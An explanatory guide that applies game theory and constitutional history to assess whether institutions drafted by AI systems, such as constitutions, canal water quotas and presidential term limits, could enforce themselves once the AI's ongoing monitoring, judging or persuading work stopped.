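# How to judge whether an institution proposed by an AI could enforce itself without the AI

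## What it means for an institution to enforce itself, and what AI systems already propose

Economists and political scientists use "institution" to mean a set of rules together with the expectations and sanctions that make people follow them. Examples include a constitution, a tax code, a fishing quota and the cleaning rota in a shared kitchen. Enforcement is whatever makes breaking a rule worse for someone than keeping it, such as a fine, a prison term, the loss of the neighbours' goodwill or, under traffic rules, a collision. An institution enforces itself when the people living under it impose these consequences on one another and find it worthwhile to do so.

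AI systems can now draft such rules. An institution is AI-proposed if an AI system produced the main design of its rules, whoever adopted them. The design may read well but work only while the AI continues to watch, advise or judge. Anyone thinking of adopting one needs a way to check this first.

### Rules that hold without a guard

Suppose the rule is to drive on the right, and a share *p* of oncoming drivers follow it while the rest drive on the left. A driver who keeps right risks a collision with the share 1 − *p*, and a driver who keeps left risks one with the share *p*. Keeping right is therefore safer whenever *p* is more than one half, and when *p* is close to 1, this is obvious to drivers without any police. Everyone keeping right is what game theorists call an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct.

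If every driver moved to the left together, they would all be as safe as before, so the road has two equilibria, and safety alone doesn't determine which one drivers adopt. Custom or an announcement can settle it. Sweden moved its traffic from left to right on a single morning in September 1967. The government picked the date, changed the road signs and told everybody. After that, the new rule held for the same reason as the old one, which is that no driver would be safer switching sides alone. No case is easier for an outside designer, human or machine, because the designer only has to propose the rule and make sure everyone has heard of it, and is not needed afterward.

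The speed limit on the same road needs patrols, because a driver who speeds while others do not gets home earlier. The patrols in turn need officers who would rather write tickets than take bribes. An institution that includes punishment can still enforce itself, but we then also have to explain why the people who punish do their job. An institution is therefore self-enforcing if people obey it because everyone with the power to break the rules, including those who punish breaches, is better off obeying. The definition does not require the rules to be good, so a well-run tyranny can meet it.

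A president who loses an election and leaves office is a much harder case, because the loser commands the people who would have to carry out the removal. To stay on, a defeated president needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep paying salaries and judges not to intervene. Each of them has to guess what the others will do. A general who refuses an unlawful order alone may end up in prison, but risks little if the whole officer corps refuses too. It can be an equilibrium for everyone to keep obeying, so that the president stays, or for everyone to be ready to stop, so that the president expects this and leaves. A written constitution can make the second outcome more likely by fixing a line that everyone knows, such as the date on which a term ends, so that they all recognise a breach at the same time. Such a line is a focal point, a publicly known rule that lets people expect the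 same response from one another. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a formal theory of how constitutions hold around this idea.

Writing a rule down does little by itself to enforce it. Many modern constitutions declare certain rules unamendable. Germany's protects human dignity this way, and Turkey's protects the national flag. Richard Albert (2025), who directs constitutional studies at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in an October newsletter that such clauses matter only in rare circumstances, such as when a court of last resort is both willing and able to enforce the clause against those who defy it. A court has no army, so it can do this only if officials and soldiers will follow a judgment they dislike. Adding another body to enforce the court's judgments raises the same question about that body. In a self-enforcing institution, each group does its part because it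 expects the others to do theirs.

### Suggesting rules, helping people agree, and keeping the rules working

Suppose forty farmers who draw water from one canal ask an AI system for help. It can suggest a rule, such as a quota for each farm that shrinks in dry months. It can help the farmers agree by collecting their objections, explaining the draft to each of them and looking for a version that most will accept. After they adopt the rule, the AI can keep it working by reading the meters, naming whoever has taken too much, settling disputes or closing a sluice gate. Only this last kind of work is AI support, meaning any continuing job an AI does for an institution after adoption. If the AI vanished the day after the vote, the farmers would still have the quota and the agreement, but no one would be reading the meters.

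The AI's work counts as drafting until the farmers adopt the institution, and as support after that. They could move from one to the other without noticing, for example by having the model recalculate the quotas every spring.

People have already tried or proposed all of these uses. Canopy Forum's *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (2025) recounts a scholar's experiments in asking ChatGPT about a new constitution for Louisiana, first in April 2024 and again around June 2025. By then the scholar had found that results were hard to reproduce because the system keeps changing. This is only a nuisance when the AI suggests an institution, since the text stays the same once people have adopted it. It is a serious problem when the institution depends on the AI for support, because a supplier who updates the model in July changes the canal's referee in the middle of the season.

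*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists several uses of AI for helping people agree: a platform on which citizens help to identify the key issues in a bill, a tool that summarises legislation for them, and another through which they can help set the agenda of a citizens' assembly (a panel of ordinary people who hear experts, debate and make recommendations). Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* goes much further, claiming that it is already possible to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week, and that the best models could together turn the answers into something like a global constitution for AI that most people would find acceptable. That may be right, but people who find a rule acceptable may still break it. All forty farmers may sincerely approve of the quota in March and still be tempted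 to break it in August, when the maize is dying and nobody is checking.

Institutions that no AI designed can also come to depend on AI support. The US Constitution, written in 1787, acquires such support as soon as judges rely on a language model to decide cases under it. Coan and Surden (2025) examine what happens when judges ask a model what a constitution means. A model given the text of the US Constitution and the relevant precedents will return a coherent and persuasive analysis of abortion regulation or affirmative action. Coan and Surden urge caution because the answers change with the framing of the question, while the model's apparent objectivity may mislead a judge.

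### The case for using AI to write constitutions

The most direct argument for bringing AI into constitution-writing comes from *Should AI Write Your Constitution?*, a 2025 draft article by Albert and Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law at the same university. They argue that AI can already write a constitution for any country in the world, but grant that most people will first respond to the idea with an emphatic no. They find this response understandable because a people exercises no greater power than placing itself under a higher law by its own consent. But making a constitution, they reply, takes many separate steps, which call for different amounts of popular participation. They conclude that people and AI could sensibly work together on some of these steps, or that AI could even do them alone.

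The abstract claims a role for AI in only "some" steps of constitution-making, but in a July newsletter announcing the paper, Albert (2025) wrote that designers can and should use AI in each of the key steps. The two statements are compatible if AI assists throughout and works alone only in some steps. The authors also attach conditions, which they call the Democracy Shield: protections for popular sovereignty, participatory democracy and sociological legitimacy, which is roughly whether people regard the constitution as rightful. They drew partly on a survey of constitution writers from around the world, which they discussed with the law professor Brian Frye in the podcast episode *Richard Albert & Kevin Frazier on Using AI to Draft Constitutions*. The episode also covers where they think AI should not be used.

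Albert describes two of the jobs more concretely in Retro Report's *An Enlightened Idea*, a short documentary about the sources of the US Constitution. He says an AI can read all of the world's constitutions, in any language, and report how other countries have dealt with a similar problem. It can also gather what people want for themselves and how they feel about a draft before they vote on it. He adds that the people's values and views should remain sacred.

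An AI can suggest rules by reading the world's constitutions and help people agree by gathering their opinions. Both jobs end at ratification, so neither is AI support. The Democracy Shield also mainly protects the adoption process. It may encourage obedience too, because people who see a constitution as their own have more reason to defend it and to expect their neighbours to do the same. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show what a general would do if a defeated president called for help twenty years later.

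"AI constitution" can mean a constitution that an AI proposes for governing people, but it now more commonly means a public document in which a developer lays down principles and rules for its own models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) sets out this second meaning.

### Bills drafted with chatbots, and a proposal to set a limit

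AI has entered ordinary lawmaking faster than constitution-making. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) lists several cases that lawmakers disclosed themselves. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. The same year Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, said he had used ChatGPT to draft parts of federal legislation. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used it to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. The company FiscalNote now sells a platform that tracks legislation, assists with drafting and forecasts a bill's chances of passing. Its clients include federal, state and local agencies.

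These are modest cases. Khanna and Kolodin used the chatbot for part of a text, so the main design may well have been human, and human courts and agencies would enforce any of these bills that became law. A New York tenant would have the same protection if ChatGPT disappeared. The number of AI-drafted rules could grow quickly, though. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, predicts that generative AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting of laws, and will make campaigns better at mobilising voters and tailoring persuasion to each of them. The article warns that deliberation will suffer. If that is right, more AI-drafted rules will reach the ballot, and each will get less scrutiny.

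On 7 December 2026, NPR reported that Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution that day. It would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, and any law made in breach of it would be invalid. It would still allow AI as a tool for research or analysis, and it is not an outright ban on AI in drafting. Krell told NPR that AI can be "incredibly helpful" in compiling, comparing and summarising laws. She chose an amendment over a bill because an amendment has to go to the voters. The proposal is not yet in force, and it first needs a two-thirds majority in each house of the legislature, whose session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

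Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgment, or what process would reveal its role. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule has to be precise about what people may not use and who may not use it. The difficulty existed before AI, since staff members often draft bills and lobbyists often write proposals that legislators adopt with few or no changes. A legislator who barely reads a draft decides about as little whether a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it.

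Krell's rule has a serious enforcement problem. A legislator who lets a chatbot decide breaks it in private, whereas a president who stays past the end of a term does so in public. Even two honest observers who knew all the facts could disagree about whether the legislator had broken the rule. If people can't tell when a breach has occurred, they have little reason to expect a penalty. The amendment would need a requirement that people can see being met or broken, perhaps a duty to disclose or to keep drafting records, before it could work as a focal point.

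Even a perfectly enforceable version of the amendment would leave open whether the laws themselves would hold, because the amendment concerns who made the choices before a law passed. Legislators could write a statute entirely by themselves that depends permanently on an AI to detect violations, and a chatbot could write an entire rule that is as stable as the convention of keeping to the right.

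### The removal test

An institution passes the test if everyone with the power to break its rules, including those who punish breaches, would still be better off obeying them after the AI stopped all its ongoing work for the institution and nothing else changed. Human courts, police and clerks stay in place, and so does plain equipment such as a water meter. A judge can apply the test on paper, by working out what each party would do, or in practice, by switching the AI off and watching. If the quota would survive without the AI, the institution passes, even if the farmers keep the AI because it reads forty water meters faster than they can.

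One reason for the test is that an institution can lose its AI support when software breaks, a supplier closes or retires a model, or a government intervenes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses the US government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's model Claude and the problem of a model that has become too deeply integrated to remove. An institution that depends on such a model may lose it at short notice and has no orderly way to do without it. Calo worries that legislators who rely on AI may never learn to write laws, which is one way an institution could become this dependent.

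The other reason is that whoever controls support an institution cannot do without has power over it, regardless of its written rules. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an arrangement in which one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the rules, while the people inside have "no exit and no voice". The essay argues for a rival arrangement, and its description is stark as a result, but a firm can have this kind of power without bad intentions. The company that reads the canal's meters could raise its price every year or ask for a seat on the farmers' board. Even if it never threatened to leave, the farmers would have to weigh each request against the risk of a summer without readings.

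The parts of this test come from the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, data on how long constitutions last, experiments in which people play under rules that an AI designed, and writing on AI and political power. No single work sets out the whole test. Each part has its own evidence, but the claim that together they make a good test of AI-proposed institutions is an inference, and nobody has yet checked it against a large set of real cases.

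The steps run roughly from the cheap to the expensive, so that a hopeless design fails early:

1. Write the proposal down as a game: who could break the rules, what they would gain, and what would stop them.
2. List every job the AI does after adoption, and work out what happens without each.
3. Try the rules on people, with the AI switched off.
4. Compare the design with the record of national constitutions.
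5. Look at cases in which an outside power upheld the rules and then left.
6. Check whether the institution will come to depend on the AI over time, even if it does not at the start.
7. Check that those living under the rules can still change them.
8. Check that members can leave, and that the institution can leave its AI supplier.
9. If the design fails, decide whether to repair it, limit it or reject it.

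## Writing the proposal down as a game: who could break the rules, and what would stop them

To find out whether people would follow the rules in a draft constitution or quota scheme, an assessor can rewrite the draft as a game in the economist's sense, listing the people involved, the moves open to each, and what each gets from every combination of moves. For each rule, the assessor writes down who could break it, what they would gain, who would respond, and why the responders would bother.

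A farmer on the canal can open her gate at night and save her maize. Her neighbours could respond by refusing to lend her a tractor, if enough of them think it worth the quarrel. The clerk who reads the meters can break the rules by taking a bribe to record a low reading, so the list of possible rule-breakers includes the clerk too.

The list has to include illegal moves, which a draft usually leaves out because it describes how people are supposed to behave. Economists often check an equilibrium only against the moves that the rules allow, but a bidder in an auction may have no better legal bid and still do better by bribing the auctioneer. This is why Hurwicz (2007), in his economics Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, denied that an equilibrium always enforces itself. He called the game with every feasible move, legal or not, the true game, and counted enforcement as successful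 when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A self-enforcing institution is therefore an equilibrium of the true game.

Hurwicz also considered a stricter standard, under which obeying must be in a person's interest whatever anyone else does. He preferred a weaker one, because a normally law-abiding person may do badly by obeying when everyone else is breaking the law. Under the weaker standard, whether a rule holds depends partly on what people expect each other to do.

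### A ruler and two citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a problem of this kind. A ruler can leave two citizens alone, or take wealth from one or both of them. The citizens then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge the ruler. Each citizen who challenges loses something by doing so, and the challenge works only if both take part.

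The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned Weingast's game into a laboratory experiment, with payoffs that make it easy to follow. In Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, a successful seizure costs the victim 6 and brings the ruler 3, and the rest goes to waste. A ruler who takes from only one citizen passes 1 of those 3 to the other, as a bribe. Suppose also that challenging costs each challenger 1, and that a ruler whom both citizens challenge ends up worse off than one who leaves them alone. If the ruler takes from Ana and bribes Ben, each of them gains or loses as follows, compared with no seizure at all:

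| | Ana | Ben | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither challenges | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Only Ana challenges | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| Only Ben challenges | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Both challenge | −1 | −1 | worse off |

Whatever Ana does, Ben does better by staying quiet. Ana can work this out, so she stays quiet too and loses 6 instead of 7. The ruler survives, and Ana and Ben lose 5 between them, when together they would have lost only 2 by stopping the seizure.

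A ruler who takes from both citizens gives them a common interest in resisting. If Ana challenges the ruler, she loses 1 for certain, but she avoids losing 6 if Ben challenges too. If she thinks he will do so with probability *p*, she should challenge when *p* is above one-sixth. If she would lose 5 by challenging, because she might go to prison, *p* would have to be above five-sixths. It is stable for both to resist and also for both to submit, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

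Cason and Mui find three equilibria when the game is played once, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In one, the ruler takes from both citizens, who submit because each expects the other to. In the other two, the ruler takes from either Ana or Ben and bribes the other. Leaving everyone alone would produce the largest total payoff, but it isn't an equilibrium. The threat of joint resistance could deter a ruler who had to treat both citizens alike, but a ruler who can share the spoils can bribe one of them to submit.

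Weingast's solution is to have citizens and rulers interact repeatedly. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect to challenge any seizure, and expect that whoever stands aside once will get no help afterward. Taking the bribe leaves Ben 2 better off in this round than challenging would (+1 instead of −1), but the ruler can then take 6 from him in every later round. If Ben values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now, he should challenge when 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 2, which is true when *δ* is at least one-quarter. Most people are more patient than that. But the bad outcomes are still equilibria in the repeated game, so repetition makes the good outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

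The ruler can also remember who resisted, and make Ben the next victim for standing up for Ana. Cason and Mui call repetition "a two-edged sword" for this reason. In their experiment, participants playing the leader did retaliate this way, and even with repetition they divided the other two players at least half the time. When the experimenters shuffled the labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, players who had received the bribe became significantly more likely to resist.

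Letting the two players tell each other privately what they intended to do also cut such seizures substantially, and what the bribed player said mattered most. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that joint resistance succeeded 58% of the time when players could send free-form messages, compared with 15% when communication was more restricted. Nobody in a laboratory risks prison, so these percentages do not carry over to a country. But the results give an assessor reason to check whether people who might resist could talk to each other under the draft, and whether those in power could identify whoever objects first.

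A clear public limit also helps, without changing any of the payoffs. Suppose Ben would resist if he were sure of Ana, but doesn't know whether she regards what the ruler did as a breach. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) studies citizens who each have only a private signal of how the government is performing, such as their own welfare, and who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel. Ben can't tell whether he is suffering from bad government or just a bad year, or how many others feel the same. A constitutional ban on "unreasonable taxation" wouldn't help him much, but if the constitution forbids any new tax without a vote of the assembly, he and Ana both know when the ruler has broken the rule, and each knows that the other knows. This raises *p*, and may raise it enough for Ben to resist.

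The ruler must also have something to lose by breaking the limit. In *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, Leeson and Suarez (2016) list three requirements for a self-enforcing constitution: clear and public limits, benefits for the ruler as well as the citizens, and provisions that serve every politically important group. They find that the 1215 charter did not meet all three, but the final reissued version of 1225 did. King John rejected the 1215 charter within 90 days, and England returned to civil war.

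The 1215 Magna Carta let a committee of twenty-five barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word, and the reissues dropped this clause. Leeson and Suarez point out that a ruler may prefer the chance of winning a war to a promise that leaves him a ruler in name only. It is hard to compare the 1215 text with the reissues cleanly, since John died in 1216 and his heir was a child. Still, an assessor should be suspicious of a draft that looks strong because it would ruin whoever is in office.

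### Three questions to put to a draft

Most national constitutions last less than two decades, but the US constitution has lasted more than two centuries. To explain the difference, *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics, create focal points against abuse by officials, and allow adaptation over time. An assessor can ask whether a draft meets each of these conditions.

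*What is the worst that the next winner could lawfully do to each group able to wreck the arrangement?* The winner may be a new president, a new majority in parliament, or downstream farmers who have outvoted the upstream ones. If the worst is ruin, the threatened group has good reason to attempt a coup, secede or dig through the canal bank. Jacobi and her colleagues give the example of the Takings Clause of the US Constitution. It requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so landowners who lose an election keep either their land or its value.

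*Would people on opposite sides, seeing the same event, agree that it was a breach, and would each know that the other agreed?* The Takings Clause also helped here, at a time when few state constitutions offered similar protection. It is hard to get people to agree on what counts as a breach in quiet times. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often form out of crises, such as England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. A crisis gets everybody's attention. An AI system can produce an excellent draft without a crisis, but people can rally around the limits in that draft only if they know them and know that others do too.

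*When the rule stops suiting someone who can break it, how could members change it, and who could block the change?* Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States before the Constitution of 1787, any state could block an amendment. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress depended on the states for money but could not punish a state that did not pay, so each state gained by leaving the burden to the others. James Madison later blamed a "mistaken confidence" in the good faith of the state legislatures. Everyone could see the problem by the early 1780s, but Rhode Island alone blocked a proposed import duty of 5%.

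Adapting the rules can weaken the focal point, because people cannot coordinate around a limit that changes every spring. A draft can avoid this by fixing a few limits and letting the rest change easily. For instance, the farmers might fix the rule that every farm gets some water in a drought, and vote each year on how much.

### The balance between free and slave states

Weingast and his co-authors have worked out the theory most fully for the early United States. In *American Civil War Project* (2002), the summary of an unfinished book, Weingast asks how the country stayed a constitutional democracy for over three generations and then fell into civil war. He assumes that the slaveholding South would take part only if its property in slaves was safe. The Constitution protected slavery in several ways. For example, the three-fifths clause gave the South extra seats in the House of Representatives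 by counting each slave as three-fifths of a person. Weingast argues that these protections together were not enough to stop an antislavery coalition.

In his account, an informal rule supplied the missing protection. By 1796 there were eight free states and eight slave states, and from then until 1850 Congress admitted new states in pairs. Each state has two senators, so each section could block national legislation in the Senate. With this veto in place, northern politicians had something to lose by attacking slavery and could not succeed, so most did not try. In the game, the balance lowered the stakes. It also adapted, since the compromises of 1820 and 1850 extended it to new territory.

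The balance broke down in the 1850s. Slaves became more expensive as the cotton economy grew, and slavery was no longer profitable in the West, so there was no obvious next slave state to pair with a free one. Mass immigration enlarged the North, and the voters who decided national elections became less sympathetic to the South. Democratic leaders tried and failed to admit Kansas as a slave state. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but opposed its expansion, and stopping expansion would have ended the balance permanently. Even slaveholders who believed him knew that he could not bind the next president. After he won the 1860 election, eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

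The account explains both the long peace and the timing of its end by the same mechanism, which an explanation built on Lincoln's character could not do. But it covers only one country, and prices, immigration and party politics all changed in the same decade, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly. Weingast and his co-authors also describe the war in more than one way. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast call it a crisis rooted in two incompatible visions of the Union rather than a constitutional failure as such.

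If Weingast is right, the most important rule, the pairing of states, was not in the constitution's text. An AI that had read every constitution in the world, as Albert suggests one could, would miss that rule even though it would find the three-fifths clause. An assessor therefore has to ask people in the country or on the canal which unwritten understandings the current peace depends on, because a new draft may break one without mentioning it.

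The case also shows that self-enforcement has little to do with justice. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that American democracy would have been self-enforcing by about 1800 but for slavery, and that it became so again after the Compromise of 1877, "for white males". The balance rule kept the peace between two groups of free people at the expense of those they enslaved, whose consent it did not need. The people a rule may hurt most need a separate list, because a list of those able to break it will leave them out.

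### How far to lower the stakes

Some constitutional rules deliberately stop majorities from getting their way, such as equal representation for states of unequal population, supermajority requirements and courts that strike down laws. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) argues that such rules can help a constitution survive, and that the many scholars who consider them a basic flaw of the US Constitution overlook this. It claims that all successful constitutions limit the stakes of power, because powerful groups that feel threatened tend to support action outside the constitution. On this account, a constitution that responds more fully to majorities raises the stakes and so becomes less stable. The paper concludes that majoritarians should welcome rules that protect groups able to disrupt the constitution.

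This argument matters when AI is used to collect opinions and turn them into a draft, because a text built from what most people want may threaten the minority that commands the army. But if protection goes to whoever could wreck the constitution, every group has a reason to look dangerous, and the weak get nothing. The claim about all successful constitutions is also hard to test unless someone measures the stakes before knowing which constitutions survived. Otherwise it is too easy to infer from a constitution's survival that its stakes were low.

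Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, answers more exactly how low the stakes should be. In the model, two parties repeatedly disagree about something, such as how to divide national income. A constitution lets the winner of each contest, such as an election, choose the division within a limit. If the loser rejects the result, or the winner ignores the limit, the parties settle the dispute by fighting from then on, and whoever wins the fight takes everything. No higher authority makes the parties comply. Grossman insists that they must choose to abide, because coercing a party that refuses is itself the civil conflict that the constitution was meant to avoid.

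To see how the conditions work in a simple case, suppose both parties are equally likely to win an election or a fight, and each values a payoff next period at 80% of the same payoff now. Let the whole prize be worth 1 per period, let fighting reduce each side's payoff by *c* per period, and let the limit give the winner of an election a share *x* of the prize.

- The winner could grab everything now and gain 1 − *x*, at the price of fighting in every later period, which costs 4*c* in today's terms. The winner respects the limit if 1 − *x* is no more than 4*c*.
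- The loser gets *x* − ½ less than an even split. Fighting would give an even split on average, but costs 5*c* in today's terms because it starts at once. The loser accepts defeat if *x* − ½ is no more than 5*c*.

If the losses from fighting equal 10% of the prize, any winner's share of 60% or more will hold. At 6%, the share has to be between 76% and 80%. At 5%, the winner demands at least 80% and the loser will concede no more than 75%, so no constitution can settle the dispute. The more the prize matters, the smaller these losses are relative to it, so Grossman's first condition is that neither party regards the dispute as too important compared with the losses from fighting.

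The second condition is that neither party has too big an advantage in a fight. A party that would probably win a war accepts losing an election only if the winner takes very little, and a winner who may take very little has little reason to respect that limit. If each side would lose the equivalent of 6% of the prize by fighting, the conditions already fail once one party's chance of winning a fight exceeds 54%.

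Lowering the stakes can therefore go too far. In the 6% case, the winner would ignore a generous-looking draft that limited it to 60%. But the model assumes that the winner can grab the whole prize before anyone reacts. Where courts or officials can stop the grab at once, tighter limits will hold. The exact percentages also depend on both sides knowing the odds and costs of a war, which real parties usually misjudge. Grossman applied the theory to the secession of 1861 and to Germany in 1933, where repeated attempts to deal with social divisions constitutionally ended in a Nazi dictatorship.

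### Who guards the guards

The enforcers who could stop a grab, such as courts and officials, could also take bribes. If every enforcer needs another enforcer, the list of people in the game never ends, and no institution could enforce itself. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's version of this objection. He answered that the list can end in several ways.

The chain of enforcement can end in a physical device, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone driving out through the wrong exit, though somebody still has to maintain the spikes. It can end with people who have both power and scruples, whom Hurwicz called intervenors. He thought they were rare but existed, and that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges. Or it can end with voters, who can remove elected supervisors for ignoring corrupt officials. That threat gives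 the supervisors a reason to keep the officials honest.

Self-interest can also lead people to enforce rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting, which protected them from blame and helped their careers. A designer can try to include people who would likewise benefit from exposing violations, for instance by letting a rival party appoint the auditor.

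The guards can also watch each other in a circle. Suppose one guard minds the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. If the first also watches the third, every guard has a watcher. Three guards are then enough, provided, as Hurwicz says, that watching keeps people honest. But the three could also agree to split the treasure. Then none of them would gain by reporting the others, so the circle has a corrupt equilibrium as well as an honest one. Hurwicz's reply shows that enforcement doesn't need an infinite number of guards, but not that any given set of guards will behave.

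A draft that puts an AI system at the top of the chain stops the regress only for as long as the AI runs. An AI looks like an ideal intervenor because it has no relatives to favor and no use for a bribe, but for the removal test, the assessor has to delete it from the draft and check who is left to intervene.

Ordinary people are often the ones left to enforce the rules. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give an account of law that assumes neither a government able to punish nor people who simply like obeying rules. They complain that most scholars assume one or the other. In their account, people punish wrongdoers themselves, by refusing to deal with them or by damaging their reputations, and this works when enough people do it together. People need a reason to take part, and they need to agree on what deserves punishment. Law begins, on this account,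 when an institution can state publicly which conduct counts as wrong and people use what it states to coordinate their punishments.

A farmer on the canal who stops lending her tractor to a water thief loses a friend and achieves nothing if nobody else acts against the thief. She is more willing to do it if the farmers' committee has named the thief under a rule they all know and she expects the same rule to protect her next year. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the arrangement can last only if the rules are clear, open, stable and general. Lawyers usually praise these qualities for their fairness, but they matter here because the enforcers are volunteers who can stop at any time.

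Losing the use of a neighbour's tractor may deter a farmer, but by the same logic, deterring someone with an army requires soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to withdraw their cooperation together. Hadfield and Weingast also admit that they do not yet know how to build legal order where none exists. They point to two decades of largely failed efforts in poor countries and former communist states. Practitioners in this field usually equate the rule of law with particular institutions, such as written laws and a judiciary. AI-written drafts could repeat this mistake, because a model trained on the constitutions of stable countries can copy their courts and clauses but not the expectations that make people obey them.

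### A term limit, filled in

Suppose an AI drafts the rule "Nobody may serve more than two five-year terms as president, and the second term ends at noon on 1 June." The deadline is a good focal point because everyone can tell when it has passed. But a president who wants to stay in office has more than one way to try, and each requires other people's help.

Research on why presidents get or don't get that help fills in some of the rows. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that officials have a reason to refuse unlawful orders when they expect a later, law-abiding government not to uphold what those orders set up. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, finds that public support for a populist leader, corruption, and weak separation of powers make it easier for a leader to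 get public authorities to act together outside the constitution. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler's promises to supporters are believable only if the supporters have a court or council where they can hold the ruler to account. A president's promise to reward a general for help in staying on is therefore less believable, since a president who has escaped every check can also break that promise.

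The AI that wrote the rule is not among the responders, so the rule does not depend on it. Whether the rule holds depends on how believable the answers in the fourth column are in the country concerned. The easiest weakness to fix is repeal by the president's own party. A clause applying any change in the limit only to future presidents would remove most of the gain from repeal.

| Who could break the rule, or help to | What they would gain | Who would respond | Why they would bother | Where the draft is weak |
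|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president, by staying after 1 June | Power, income, safety from prosecution | Officers, officials and voters | Each expects the others to treat noon on 1 June as the end | A president who expects prison after leaving has little to lose by staying |
| The president's party, by repealing the limit | Seats and patronage | Ambitious rivals inside the party, and the opposition | The rivals want the job themselves | The draft does not stop a repeal from helping the sitting president |
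| The top court, by ruling that the first term does not count | Favour and reappointment | Opposition parties, lawyers, officials who must apply the ruling | Everyone can see that the ruling strains a plain text | The draft does not mention partial terms, or terms served before adoption |
| Generals, by obeying the president after 1 June | Promotion and money | Other officers | They fear punishment by the next government, and doubt the president's promises | The president can replace the top officers in the final year |
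| Officials, by continuing to pay salaries and sign orders | Their jobs, and a quiet life | The next lawful government | It has no reason to uphold orders from a president without a mandate | This deters officials only if they expect lawful government to return |
| The president's supporters, by backing a third term | Policies they like, or a share of the spoils, like Ben's bribe | Other voters, and supporters who think ahead | A president free of limits can turn on them later | A popular president in good times can afford a large bribe |

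## Listing the jobs the AI does and working out what happens without each

The two-term limit needs no AI after adoption, but many AI-drafted schemes will. A model asked to design a water quota may well propose that an AI system read the meters, set the quotas and hear complaints. The assessor's next step is therefore to list every number, decision, message and penalty the rules will need once in force, and who or what will produce each.

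The list should include jobs that the draft never mentions. If the chair of the farmers' committee asks a chatbot how to settle every quarrel, the chatbot is acting as a judge, and the other farmers may not find this out until the chatbot stops working.

### Six jobs

Most AI support falls into six jobs. On the canal they look like this:

| Job | What the AI does | What the farmers lose without it | What could replace it |
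|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the meters and reports who took too much | Most of the chance of noticing a theft | Neighbours on watch, or a paid clerk |
| Calculator | Works out each farm's quota from snow and rain | The number that everyone is supposed to obey | A printed formula |
| Judge | Decides whether a high reading was a theft or a leak | An answer that both sides expect to be final | A panel named in advance |
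| Mediator | Hears each farm's needs in private and advises it when to draw | Coordination that depends on secrets | A calendar, a trusted person, or organised talk |
| Enforcer | Shuts the gate of a farm that broke the rules | The penalty | Neighbours willing to lock the gate |
| Persuader | Explains the quota and talks farmers out of cheating | Some of the willingness to comply | Meetings and respected neighbours |

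The AI's job as calculator is usually the easiest to replace. If the quota comes from a formula, the farmers can print it and check that two people working by hand get the same answer. If it comes from a model that combines soil, weather and past use in a way nobody can reproduce, then without the AI the farmers must respect a quota they can't work out. A cruder formula may be worth accepting for this reason alone.

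When the AI's job is to judge disputes, the farmers may care less about the quality of the ruling than about having one answer that they all expect each other to accept. A human panel can provide that, but only if the draft names the panel in advance. Otherwise, once the AI is gone, the farmers will first argue over who should decide their disputes.

The AI's job as persuader is easy to overlook. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled trials in which language models shifted people's stated positions at least as well as humans did. An AI that sends each farmer a well-judged message every August might reduce theft. But the messages don't change what a farmer gains by stealing or what she loses if the others catch her, so an institution that needs them does not enforce itself. If the effect fades slowly after the messages stop, a short trial with the AI switched off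 would miss this dependence.

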